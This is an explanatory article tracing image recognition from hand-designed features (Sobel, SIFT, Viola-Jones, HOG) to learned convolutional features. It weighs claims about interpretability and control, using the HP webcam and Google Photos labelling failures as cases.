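# From hand-engineered to learned features in computer vision, and what happened to interpretability and control

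## Designed and learned features in image recognition

Image recognition is the branch of computer vision concerned with identifying what a picture contains, such as a face, a pedestrian or a diseased retina. A recognition program receives an image as a grid of numbers and returns a label or a location. It computes intermediate quantities, called features, from the image and uses them to reach its decision. A feature can be as simple as the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels, or it can be a value deep inside a neural network that nobody has a name for.

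For decades, engineers designed most features by hand, writing the formulas before using any training data. After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the field moved to learned features, where an engineer fixes only the general form of the calculation and a fitting procedure sets the numbers in it from examples. Recognition improved a great deal, but many people in the field think something was lost. *Deep Learning vs. Traditional Computer Vision* (O' Mahony, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) credits the older methods with "full transparency" and notes that critics call deep networks black boxes.

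### Why raw pixels are a poor basis for a decision

A greyscale image is a table of brightness values, often from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose four neighbouring pixels, running from a dark coat to a pale wall, have the values 10, 10, 80, 80. A stronger lamp might change them to 60, 60, 130, 130, even though the scene is the same. The difference between the second and third pixels is still 70, so it is a better thing to measure than the brightness values themselves. A feature is invariant to a given change in the image if it stays the same under that change, as this difference does when brightness is added.

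The linear classifier, the simplest decision rule in common use, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning, explain that it fails on raw pixels because it can only divide the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, may differ at almost every pixel if the pose and background change, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar snow may differ at very few. No flat boundary through pixel space puts both Samoyeds on one side and the wolf on the other. The classifier needs a better representation, meaning the full set of feature values that the system holds for an image at one stage. That representation must respond to the small differences between dog and wolf and ignore the large differences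 between poses.

### Edges, corners and colour segments

An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply. The Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges, is a 3×3 grid of numbers. The grid below is from *Edge Detection* (Girod, 2013), and beside it is a small image with a dark left half and a bright right half.

```
image                       filter
10  10  10  80  80  80      -1   0   1
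10  10  10  80  80  80      -2   0   2
10  10  10  80  80  80      -1   0   1
```

The program lays the filter over the leftmost 3×3 block, multiplies each pixel by the number on top of it, and adds the nine products. The left and right columns of the block are equal, so their products cancel and the sum is 0. One pixel further right, the block has 10s on its left and 80s on its right, and the sum is (−10 + 80) + (−20 + 160) + (−10 + 80) = 280. The next position also gives 280 and the last gives 0. The output row is 0, 280, 280, 0, and the edge in it is two pixels wide.

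A second filter, the first one turned by 90 degrees, measures change from top to bottom and gives 0 everywhere on this image. The program combines the two results, Gx and Gy, into an edge strength, √(Gx² + Gy²), and an angle. It then marks an edge wherever the strength exceeds a threshold, which a person has to pick. *Sobel Edge Detector*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, shows how fragile this choice can be. On a clean test image, a threshold of 150 separates the edges from the background. When random noise with a standard deviation of 15 is added, no threshold removes all the noise and keeps the edges.

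A corner is a point where brightness changes in every direction. In *A Combined Corner and Edge Detector*, Harris and Stephens (1988) test for corners by considering how much the contents of a small window on the image change when the window shifts slightly. On a blank wall, the contents change little whichever way the window shifts. On an edge, they change little when it shifts along the edge and a lot when it shifts across. At a corner, they change a lot in every direction. Two numbers, α and β, summarise how fast the contents change in the direction of greatest change and at right angles to it. The detector computes R = αβ − k(α + β)², where k is a constant that the engineer chooses. With k at 0.05, a corner with α = β = 10 gives R = 80, an edge with α = 10 and β = 0 gives R = −5, and a blank patch gives a value near zero. The sign of R separates corners from edges. Harris and Stephens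 call the formula "inspired" and show that it sorts the cases correctly, but do not derive it from a theory of corners.

A colour segment is a connected region of pixels whose colours fall within a chosen range. A rule for red might require a red value above 150 and green and blue values below 80, so a pixel of (200, 40, 30) passes. O'Mahony and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt carrying products painted red or blue, where a threshold and a pixel count are enough to tell them apart and a neural network is unnecessary. The rule is easy to understand, but it can fail when the lighting changes. If the light dims to 60 per cent, the same pixel becomes (120, 24, 18), and its red value is too low to pass.

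### SIFT and the pipeline around it

Edges and corners mark places in an image. To compare places across images, a program needs a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the patch around a point. The best known is SIFT, the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform, which *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes in full.

SIFT first looks for keypoints, places that a program can find again in another photograph of the same thing. It blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts each blurred version from the next, and keeps points whose value is higher or lower than all 26 neighbours in position and blur level. The blur level at which a point stands out gives its scale. Further tests discard points with low contrast and points whose position along an edge is uncertain. In one of Lowe's examples, these tests cut 832 candidates to 536. The program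 then finds the main direction of brightness change around each keypoint and uses it as the keypoint's orientation. Finally, it divides the patch around the keypoint into a 4×4 grid of cells and records how much the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers. Because the program measures everything relative to the keypoint's scale and orientation, these numbers stay nearly the same when the camera moves back or tilts.

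The SIFT descriptor's behaviour under changed lighting follows from its formula. Its 128 numbers come from differences between pixels, so a constant added to every pixel cancels out. Multiplying every pixel by a constant multiplies all 128 numbers by the same constant, but the last step removes this factor by rescaling the vector to unit length. Lowe notes that this reasoning doesn't cover cases such as a saturated camera sensor or a lamp that lights one side of an object more than the other. To reduce their effect, he caps each entry at 0.2, a value he found by experiment, and rescales again.

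A 500×500 image yields about 2,000 such descriptors, but a classifier needs one list of fixed length. Pooling combines the descriptors into that list. In the usual design, a clustering program sorts descriptors from many training images into groups, or "visual words". A new image is then represented by how often each word occurs in it, which discards the position of each patch, and a linear classifier weighs the counts. Csurka, Dance and Humenberger (2018), in *From handcrafted to deep local features*, report that this family of representations dominated image classification and retrieval for more than a decade. Only the descriptor is wholly hand-engineered, since the visual words and the classifier's weights both come from data.

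### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network uses the same arithmetic as the Sobel filter. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over the image, and at each position it multiplies them by the pixel values and adds the products. Each filter produces a map of its results, and the network passes each result through a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Each resulting value is the activation of one unit. A second layer of filters works on the maps from the first, a third on those from the second, and so on, with occasional pooling steps that keep only the largest value in a small neighbourhood. According to LeCun and colleagues, first-layer filters typically respond to edges and second-layer filters to arrangements of edges, while later layers may respond to parts of objects.

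Gradient descent sets the weights, which are the numbers in the filters. Training starts with random weights. The network processes labelled images, and an objective function measures how far its scores are from the correct labels as a single number, the error. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input to compute, for each weight in every layer, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. These rates make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with more images.

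An exercise in *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares a designed filter with a learned one. The image has six rows of eight pixels, white (1) with a black band (0) down the middle. The designed filter, [1, −1], outputs 1 at the left border of the band, −1 at the right border and 0 elsewhere. The exercise then uses gradient descent to learn a two-number filter that maps the same image to the same output. After ten steps from a random start, one run produced about [1.04, −0.93].

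The calculation is small enough to follow by hand. Call the unknown numbers a and b. In each row, the filter covers two white pixels at two positions, where it outputs a + b and should output 0. At the left border it outputs a and should output 1, and at the right border it outputs b and should output −1. The squared error over six rows is

6 × [2(a + b)² + (a − 1)² + (b + 1)²].

When a and b are both zero, the error is 12, and its slope is −12 for a and +12 for b. Changing each by 0.03 times its slope, in the opposite direction, gives a = 0.36 and b = −0.36 and reduces the error to 4.9. The next step gives a = 0.59 and b = −0.59, with an error of 2.0. With further steps, a and b approach 1 and −1.

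A learned 3×3 filter and a Sobel filter perform the same operation. They differ in how their numbers were set and whether anyone specified what those numbers are for. The exercise understates the second difference because the filter is fitted to its own correct output. In ordinary training, the only target is the label for the network's final output. Training adjusts each filter to reduce the final error, and nobody specifies what a given filter in the fifth layer, for example, should respond to. LeCun and colleagues put the number of weights in a typical system in the hundreds of millions.

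### Four things that people mean by understanding and control

Claims about transparent and opaque systems often treat four abilities as one. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) surveys explanation, conformity to rules and verification as separate research topics, and there is good reason to distinguish them.

Interpretability covers both inspecting a part, which means saying what one component computes, and explaining a whole decision, which means saying why the system gave a particular output for a particular image. A Sobel filter is easy to inspect. Explaining a decision can be hard even when every part is visible. For example, a linear classifier over 1,000 visual words computes its score for "dog" by adding 1,000 products. An engineer can print them all and still not know what word 412 looks like or why it raises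 the score.

Controllability is the ability to change or limit one stated behaviour without disturbing the rest. An adjustable number provides only part of this, because an engineer who lowers a corner detector's threshold to catch faint corners will also get more false corners from noise.

Verification means proving that a system meets a written condition for every input in a stated set. Lowe's argument about lighting is a small example, since it holds for every image in which no pixel saturates. But it covers only the descriptor, not whether a system built on SIFT recognises dogs. Some properties of learned filters can also be proved. The weights of the textbook's learned filter sum to about 0.107, while the designed filter's sum to zero, so adding 0.5 to every pixel of any image shifts the learned filter's output by about 0.05. Proof becomes difficult when millions of such filters feed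 one another through non-linear steps.

### Why designed features are said to be easier to inspect and debug

Three arguments recur for the older approach, and each is open to test on working systems.

A designed feature has a purpose that someone stated in advance. In a note reprinted in a Chinese university blog post, UESTC's *作者40年后谈Sobel算子的由来和定义*, Irwin Sobel recalls introducing his filter in a 1968 talk at Stanford titled "A 3x3 Isotropic Gradient Operator for Image Processing". An engineer can tell from the title what the output should be, and so knows that something is wrong if the filter responds strongly to a blank wall. Csurka and colleagues give examples of features that also correspond to objects, such as edges in aerial photographs, which are often roads, and blobs in factory inspection, which are often impurities. But they add that features for recognising objects and scenes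 need no such meaning, because the system uses only the statistics of the whole set. SIFT's stated purpose, for example, is to describe a patch repeatably, which isn't enough to explain why a picture should be labelled a dog.

Another argument for designed features is that they have few adjustable values. O' Mahony and colleagues write that an engineer can tweak the parameters of a traditional system when it fails, whereas a deep network has millions of parameters with complex interrelationships. Two numbers govern the complexity of Lowe's descriptor, the width of the grid and the number of directions. The complete method has more, including the starting blur (1.6), the number of blur levels per doubling of scale (3), the contrast cut-off (0.03) and the cap of 0.2, but a person can still list them on one page. In the same paragraph, however, O' Mahony and colleagues complain of "a plethora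 of parameters" that engineers must tune through long trial and error, and their count leaves out the fitted weights of the final classifier.

The last argument is that engineers can test a designed system stage by stage. Lowe took 32 photographs and rotated, rescaled and otherwise distorted them by known amounts, so he knew where every keypoint should reappear and could score each stage separately. With 10 per cent pixel noise, the orientation step still gave the right answer for 95 per cent of the keypoints that the program had found again. Most of the errors came from the first step, the search for location and scale, so an engineer would know which stage to repair. End-to-end training fits every stage from pixels to output together, and the intermediate stages have no agreed correct answer to test against. However, Lowe's tests scored how well a patch matched a distorted copy of itself.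 A high score is good evidence that a method will work for stitching photographs together or finding a known object again, but much weaker evidence that it will recognise a kind of object, because no two examples share the same patches.

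## A face detector built on brightness contrasts

Face detection means finding where the faces in a picture are, without saying whose they are. A detector must accept faces that appear in none of its training pictures, so it needs more than SIFT's repeatable description of a single patch. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, presented a face detector about 15 times faster than the quickest earlier system they could test. Zhang (2010), in a survey of the field, judged that it was most likely the face detection algorithm with the greatest impact in the 2000s. The detector slides a small square window over the image at many positions and sizes, each time deciding whether the window holds an upright face seen from the front.

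### Rectangle features and the integral image

The detector measures only differences between sums of pixel brightness. The simplest feature subtracts the sum for one rectangle from the sum for an adjacent rectangle of the same size. Other features compare a middle rectangle with the two beside it, or one diagonal pair of rectangles with the other pair. The basic window has only 576 pixels (24 × 24), but the rectangles can take so many positions and shapes that Viola and Jones counted over 180,000 possible features. The longer journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), gave the number as 160,000.

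Adding up pixels afresh for every rectangle would be slow. The detector therefore first computes an integral image, a table in which each entry is the sum of all pixels above and to the left of that position, including the pixel itself. Here is a small made-up image with a dark pair of pixels above a bright pair:

```
image               integral image
50  50  50  50       50  100  150  200
60  20  30  60      110  180  260  370
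60  90  80  60      170  330  490  660
```

The entry 260, for example, is 50 + 50 + 50 + 60 + 20 + 30. To get the sum of the dark pair (20 and 30), the program starts with 260, subtracts the 150 above and the 110 to the left, and adds back the 50 it subtracted twice, which gives 50. For the bright pair, it computes 490 − 260 − 170 + 110 = 170. The feature's value is 170 − 50 = 120. The calculation uses only six table entries because the two rectangles share a side. A 200-pixel rectangle needs no more entries than a two-pixel one, so the program can look for larger faces by enlarging the rectangles instead of resizing the image.

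### How the training data chose the features

Although each feature is quick to compute, computing every feature for every window would take too long, so Viola and Jones used training data to select a small subset. They collected 4,916 faces from a random crawl of the web, marked each one by hand, and took non-faces from about 9,500 pictures without human faces. They selected the features with AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Each weak classifier here is a single feature with a threshold and a direction, for example "classify the window as a face if the lower rectangle is brighter than the upper one by more than 30".

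In each round, AdaBoost finds the feature and threshold that classify the training windows with the lowest error, ε. It then multiplies the weight of every correctly classified window by β = ε/(1 − ε). If the error is 0.2, β is 0.25. The correctly classified windows held 0.8 of the total weight, and this falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, equal to the weight of the misclassified windows. The next round therefore favours a feature that corrects the previous one's mistakes. Each chosen feature receives a vote of log(1/β), which is 1.39 for an error of 0.2 and 0.41 for an error of 0.4. The combined classifier accepts a window if the votes for a face reach half of the total.

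The first two features that AdaBoost chose are easy to describe. One compares a band across the eyes with a band across the upper cheeks, and votes for a face if the eyes are darker. The other checks that the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. Viola and Jones recognised what these features measured by laying the rectangles over a face. The detector was already partly learned in 2001. People wrote the pool of formulas, but the choice among them, the thresholds and the votes all came from data.

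The remaining features are much harder to interpret. The features selected early had error rates between 0.1 and 0.3. Later ones had to classify the windows that earlier features got wrong, and their error rates were between 0.4 and 0.5, where 0.5 is chance. An engineer can still draw one of these later features on a face and compute its value by hand. But it only slightly adjusts a sum of other votes, and it seldom corresponds to anything one could say about faces. Viola and Jones call rectangle features "somewhat interpretable", which seems about right.

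### The cascade

Viola and Jones first built a single classifier from 200 features. It found 95 per cent of faces and wrongly accepted one non-face window in 14,084. A picture contains so many windows that, by their estimate, a practical detector can wrongly accept only about one in a million. Adding features would have made the classifier slower, and it already took 0.7 seconds per image.

Viola and Jones used a cascade, a series of classifiers in which each window must pass one stage to reach the next. The first stage in the 2004 version uses two features and rejects about half of all non-faces while keeping nearly every face. The second uses ten features and rejects 80 per cent of non-faces. Later stages train on the false alarms of earlier ones, so their examples are harder and they need more features. The pass rates multiply across stages, so ten stages that each keep 99 per cent of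 faces and let through 30 per cent of non-faces would together keep 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of faces and let through 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, of non-faces.

Rejecting most windows early saves time. The detector evaluates two features in every window, ten more in half of the windows, and another 25 in the tenth that reach the third stage, for an average of 2 + 5 + 2.5 = 9.5 per window over the first three stages. The complete 2001 detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but it evaluated an average of only ten features per window on a standard test set. It processed 15 images a second, each 384 by 288 pixels, on a 700 MHz desktop processor.

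On that test set of 507 faces, the detector found 76.1 per cent when set to allow 10 false detections and 93.9 per cent when set to allow 167. An older detector, a small neural network by Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, found 83.2 and 90.1 per cent with the same numbers of false detections. The readable features were therefore less accurate than the network at the stricter setting. An engineer can move between these settings by changing a stage's threshold or removing whole stages.

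### Which faces the detector misses

Because the measurements are simple, some failures are predictable. Viola and Jones report that the detector usually fails if something covers the eyes but usually succeeds if something covers the mouth. This fits the features that training chose first. The detector becomes unreliable when a head tilts sideways by more than about 15 degrees. They also report that it sometimes misses dark faces against a light background.

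The last weakness is surprising at first, because the detector corrects for lighting. It divides each feature by the standard deviation of brightness in the window, a measure of how widely the pixel values spread. The table shows an invented case in which background fills a quarter of the window. It lists the per-pixel difference in brightness between cheeks and eyes, but the spread is calculated as if the face were uniform.

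| Scene | Background | Cheeks | Eyes | Standard deviation | Contrast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 200 | 100 | 60 | 43 | 0.92 |
| Whole scene five times darker | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8.7 | 0.92 |
| Only the face five times darker | 200 | 20 | 12 | 78 | 0.10 |

Dimming the whole scene does not change the corrected contrast. When only the face is dark, the bright background keeps the standard deviation high, so the correction further shrinks a contrast that is already small. Viola and Jones found that a correction less sensitive to extreme pixels improved detection in such scenes, but it was too slow for their design. Darker skin reflects less light, so under the same lamp a face with darker skin is closer to the case in the last row.

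### The HP webcam

On 10 December 2009, two colleagues posted a video of an HP computer whose camera was supposed to follow the user's face. *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software* (Ferguson, 2009) reports that the picture moved to follow Wanda, who is white, but stopped moving when Desi, who is Black, took her place. On 21 December, Tony Welch, who ran HP's social media strategy, replied for the company that the software used "standard algorithms" that measured contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that the camera might have trouble detecting this contrast when too little light fell on the face.

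This nearly describes the first two Viola–Jones features. But HP did not name its algorithm, and other detectors could use the same contrasts. According to Time's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?*, HP also declined to say how involved it had been in designing the software.

Reviewers could test the explanation without seeing any code. For Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged*, a reviewer tried another HP model on herself and two colleagues. With the camera's backlight correction at its maximum, the software tracked all three. With the correction off, it stopped tracking the Black colleague but still tracked the other two. The test covered only one machine and three people, but changing the suspected cause changed the result, and the failure on a second model makes a single faulty computer an unlikely explanation. Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests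 "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009) relays a similar finding from product testers, who needed light from the front and found that people with darker skin had to sit closer.

Poor light was only part of the cause. Sensible Vision, a company that made face recognition software for some Dell computers, told Time that its own program found Desi's face in the YouTube video without trouble, so the picture held enough information for a different program. HP correctly identified a condition under which its software failed, but did not explain why it had shipped software that failed under ordinary indoor conditions.

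### The Google Photos label

Google Photos, released in May 2015, used learned image recognition to sort users' pictures into labelled groups. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer in Brooklyn, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend as "Gorillas". Other labels on his account, such as "airplanes", "skyscrapers" and "bikes", appeared to be right, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

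Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within about two hours and asked to examine the account's data to work out what had happened. He gave part of an answer in later tweets, which Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* reproduces. Google had stopped making groups with that label, but searches could still turn up photos in which the program had failed to recognise a face at all. Zunger also mentioned obscured faces, skin tones and lighting as possible causes, according to The New Daily's *Google app tags black people as ‘gorillas’* (2015). Google, too, had quickly offered likely causes, but these were circumstances in which errors occurred. Zunger did not name any quantity in the network that had pushed the score for "gorilla" above the score for "person".

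Google promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces, but its lasting public remedy was to remove the label "gorilla". *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cites a Wired investigation, published in 2018, which found that Google Photos no longer returned the label even for pictures of gorillas. Kayser-Bril, who wrote the article, also tested a different Google service on cartoon characters. Adding a dark overlay to a character's skin usually made the service label the character as an animal. Cartoons are weak evidence about photographs, but the result suggests that blocking a word in one product had not removed the underlying confusion from Google's other image recognition.

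*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (The New York Times, 2023) describes a further test, in which reporters loaded 44 images into several photo apps. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app did much the same. A Google spokesman said the company had blocked these labels because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

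Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature that uses its Gemini models. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that it struggles to find, for example, a monkey at the zoo. These complaints are about search quality and provide little evidence of whether Google still blocks the gorilla label. Users can also switch back to the classic search (Mangalam, 2026, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*), so the 2023 result may not hold for either version today. No later test of the label appears to have been published.

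### How far the two cases support the claim about transparency

The claim that HP understood its system and Google did not is partly true. HP could point to a quantity its system measured, and a reviewer could confirm with one camera setting that it mattered. For Google Photos, Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced training pictures, prejudiced labelling and the engineers' choice of objective as possible causes, and argues that nobody can tell which applies without an independent audit.

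Knowing the cause did not fix the webcam, though. HP's immediate advice was for users to adjust the lighting and camera settings. Viola and Jones had published their detector's weakness with dark faces on light backgrounds five years before the video appeared, so the general problem was known even if HP's software used a different design. Google's block, by contrast, reliably stopped one harmful output. Searches for cats and kangaroos still worked, but searches for most primates did not. The block acted on the network's output rather than on the learned features behind it, which researchers only later found ways to edit.

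The missing label is also poor evidence that Google couldn't fix the network. When the Times reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, it returned photographs of other gorillas without naming the animal, so its representation evidently distinguished gorillas well enough to match them. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, suspected that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared the damage from another mistake. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label at least for a while, since people rarely need it and an error does serious harm.

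Both failures also depended on whose faces the companies had used. Two former Google employees told the Times that the training collection had too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Laptop Mag's reviewer asked how many dark-skinned people had tested HP's software, and HP would not describe its testing to Time. No one can learn that number from the formula for a rectangle feature. Viola and Jones reported no results by skin colour. Testing before release can catch such errors even in a learned system. Years after the Photos incident, Google found during internal trials that its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and fixed the problem before customers had the product, a person familiar with the matter told the Times.

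## Object detection with gradient histograms

Object detection extends face detection to other things, such as pedestrians, cars and chairs. Viola and Jones could rely on a pattern of light and dark that most faces share. Pedestrians have no such pattern, because a person's coat may be darker or lighter than the wall behind it. Their outlines vary less, with upright edges along the legs and a curve over the head and shoulders. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) presented the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, a descriptor that captures such outlines. HOG became the most popular descriptor for object detection, and researchers later studied closely why the detectors built on it failed.

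### From pixels to 3,780 numbers

A detector for standing people slides a window 64 pixels wide and 128 pixels high over the image at many scales. At each pixel in the window, it subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's, and the upper neighbour's from the lower neighbour's. These two differences make up the gradient. If they are 40 and 30, the gradient's strength is √(40² + 30²) = 50 and its direction is about 37 degrees. In a colour image, the detector uses the colour channel with the strongest gradient at that pixel.

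The program then divides the window into cells of 8×8 pixels and makes a nine-bin histogram of the gradient directions in each cell. Each bin is 20 degrees wide, so together they cover half a circle. A change from dark to light falls in the same bin as a change from light to dark, so the dark coat and the pale coat give similar results. Every pixel adds its gradient strength to the histogram, split between the two nearest bins. The pixel in the example adds about 33 to the bin centred on 30 degrees and 17 to the bin centred on 50. The histogram does not record where in the cell each gradient lies, so an edge can move by a few pixels with little effect.

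Four neighbouring cells form a block. The program joins their histograms into a list of 36 numbers and rescales the list to a length of about one. Neighbouring blocks overlap by half, so 7 fit across the window and 15 fit down it. The whole descriptor therefore has

7 × 15 blocks × 4 cells × 9 bins = 3,780 numbers.

The window's 128 cells hold 1,152 histogram values. Each cell away from the border belongs to four blocks, so its values appear four times, each time rescaled against different neighbours. This repetition brings the total to 3,780 values, which a linear classifier uses to make the decision. People wrote the formula for every feature, and only the classifier was learned from training data.

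### What the formula guarantees under changed lighting

As with SIFT, adding a constant c to every pixel leaves the gradients unchanged, since (p + c) − (q + c) = p − q. The descriptor's 3,780 numbers therefore stay the same, and so does the classifier's decision.

Suppose instead that every pixel value is a times what it was. Every gradient becomes a times as strong but keeps its direction, so each pixel adds to the same bins as before, and a block's list of 36 numbers, v, becomes av. The rescaling step divides this list by its length, with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero:

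av / √(a²‖v‖² + ε²) = v / √(‖v‖² + ε²/a²)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the original list. The factor a would cancel exactly without ε, and it still nearly cancels in blocks that contain strong edges. For example, if ε = 1 and an image is dimmed to a tenth of its brightness, the rescaled length of a block that starts with ‖v‖ = 100 falls only from 1.000 to 0.995. In an almost blank block that starts with ‖v‖ = 1, it falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

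Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, checked the second property indirectly. They trained a network to reconstruct photographs from HOG descriptors, and the reconstructions hardly changed when they multiplied the input image by 10 or by 0.1.

Like Lowe's argument about SIFT, the proof that added brightness does not change the detector's decision takes one line of algebra, whereas proofs about deep networks need special methods. The proof does not show that the decision is correct.

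HOG also handles uneven light better than the Viola–Jones detector, which applies a single correction to the whole window. HOG rescales each block by its own contrast, so a bright area affects only the blocks that overlap it.

### Testing one design choice at a time

Dalal and Triggs varied each stage of the calculation and compared how many people the resulting detectors missed at the same rate of false alarms. A simple difference between neighbouring pixels worked better than the Sobel filter, and blurring the image first made the results worse. Nine bins over half a circle worked best for people, but a full circle, which separates dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark ones, helped with cars and motorbikes. Three ways of rescaling the blocks performed about equally well and a fourth slightly worse, but all four were much better than no rescaling. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human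 Detection* concludes that good results need fine detail in the gradients and their directions, but only coarse detail in their positions.

HOG separated people from background almost perfectly on an existing set of pedestrian pictures from MIT, so Dalal and Triggs collected a harder set of more than 1,800 images of people, known as INRIA after their institute. On this set, at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 windows, HOG missed about 10 per cent of people. Haar wavelets, close relatives of the Viola–Jones rectangles, missed about 30 per cent, and a variant of SIFT missed nearly half.

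Engineers could thus test HOG stage by stage, as Lowe had done with SIFT. But only test scores justify many of its settings, such as the nine orientation bins, which nobody derived from a theory of what people look like.

### Deformable parts

A single template for the whole body works poorly when people sit, bend or raise their arms. Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan, in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, combined a coarse HOG template for the whole object with finer templates for its parts, each of which can move at a cost. In the version that Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, examined, each part contributes the highest value that it can reach anywhere of

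part score − (aΔx + bΔy + cΔx² + dΔy²),

where Δx and Δy are the distances from the part's usual position and training sets a, b, c and d. Suppose a and b are 0, c and d are 0.3, and a head template scores 1.0 in its usual place but 2.5 two units to the right. The shifted position is worth 2.5 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.3, so the model uses it. The training pictures have boxes around whole objects but no labels for parts. As Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2009), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*, explain, training therefore alternates between choosing the best part positions under the current templates and refitting the templates. The main test was PASCAL, an annual contest in finding objects in ordinary photographs. Its measure, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards detectors that find many objects with few false alarms. The parts model doubled the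 best average precision from the 2006 contest for people and beat the best 2007 results in ten of twenty categories.

### Turning a descriptor back into a picture

Researchers could know every formula in a detector and still be unable to explain individual errors. In one PASCAL photograph, a parts model gave a high score for "car" to a patch of water. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues write in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) that researchers often could not explain such failures, which some blamed on the features, others on the training data and others on the learning algorithm. This is some evidence against the view that hand-engineered systems are easy to debug.

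To find out what the classifier had received, Vondrick and colleagues turned HOG descriptors back into pictures. No exact inverse exists, because many images share nearly the same descriptor. They instead used about a million training examples to learn a pair of dictionaries with about 1,000 entries each. Every entry in the first is a small picture, and the matching entry in the second is a piece of HOG descriptor. Training fits the entries so that the same coefficients rebuild both an image patch, x, and its descriptor, y:

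x ≈ Uα and y ≈ Vα

U holds the picture entries, V holds the HOG entries, and α lists the coefficients, most of which are zero. To invert a new descriptor, the program finds a few HOG entries whose weighted sum approximates it, then adds up the matching pictures with the same weights. If 0.7 of HOG entry 12 plus 0.3 of HOG entry 480 approximates the descriptor, the output is 0.7 of picture 12 plus 0.3 of picture 480. The program does this for overlapping squares of 5×5 cells and averages the results, which takes less than two seconds.

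Rescaling each block makes the detector robust to dim light, but it also amplifies faint gradients, which adds clutter to the detector's input. In one photograph, a man stands in a room so dark that the background is invisible. The inverted picture shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him.

Vondrick and colleagues then inverted the highest-scoring false alarms. A person detector had responded to cherries and a chair detector to buses, and the original photographs did not show why. But the inverted pictures looked like people and chairs, and the patch of water looked like a car. The researchers concluded that "the features are to blame". If water and a car have nearly the same descriptor, a better learning algorithm or more data is unlikely to separate them.

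This conclusion depends on how faithfully the pictures represent the descriptors, and later work gives some reason for doubt. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) searched directly for an image whose descriptor matched the target, then computed HOG from the reconstructed images and compared it with the original descriptors. The average error was 28 per cent for their method and 66 per cent for the paired dictionaries, so a picture that looks like a car may have a rather different descriptor from the water it is supposed to represent. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared pixels instead, and their network reached an error of 0.24 against 0.61 for the paired dictionaries. Some of that gain came from what the network had learned about photographs, since it often coloured grass and sky correctly although the descriptors contained no colour. Even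 so, HOG evidently keeps more information than the first inversions showed.

Inversion works on learned features too. Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote HOG as a small convolutional network with weights fixed by its formula, and its output was numerically indistinguishable from the standard program's. This let them apply the same inversion method to HOG and to a trained network. They also cite an earlier finding by Tatu and colleagues that specially constructed noise can make any two images nearly identical in SIFT space. Such noise is very unlikely in natural photographs, but designing a feature by hand evidently doesn't prevent someone from deliberately fooling it.

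### Whether experts could read a descriptor

Researchers usually displayed a HOG descriptor as a diagram with short strokes in each cell, using brighter strokes for stronger gradients. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of how much people could learn from these diagrams. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were asked to name the object category in 2,000 windows drawn from the 20 PASCAL categories. Three workers judged each window, and all had to pass a training course and a qualifying exam first. PhD students in computer vision at MIT also tried to name objects from the diagrams.

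| Display | Who judged it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | – | 5% |
| Standard HOG diagram | Online workers | 19% |
| Standard HOG diagram | Vision PhD students | 23% |
| Picture from paired dictionaries | Online workers | 38% |

The students did only slightly better than the online workers on the diagrams. They recognised 67 per cent of the television monitors but none of the sheep or sofas. The workers' score for people rose from 30 per cent with the diagrams to 68 per cent with the inverted pictures. The diagrams worked better than the inverted pictures for bicycles, probably because wheels produce a distinctive ring of gradients.

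Every number in a HOG descriptor has an exact meaning, and any of these students could have computed one by hand. Yet they usually could not tell from the whole descriptor what the window contained. People can understand every step of a calculation and still be unable to interpret its result. In this case, the best aid to interpreting the result was itself learned from data.

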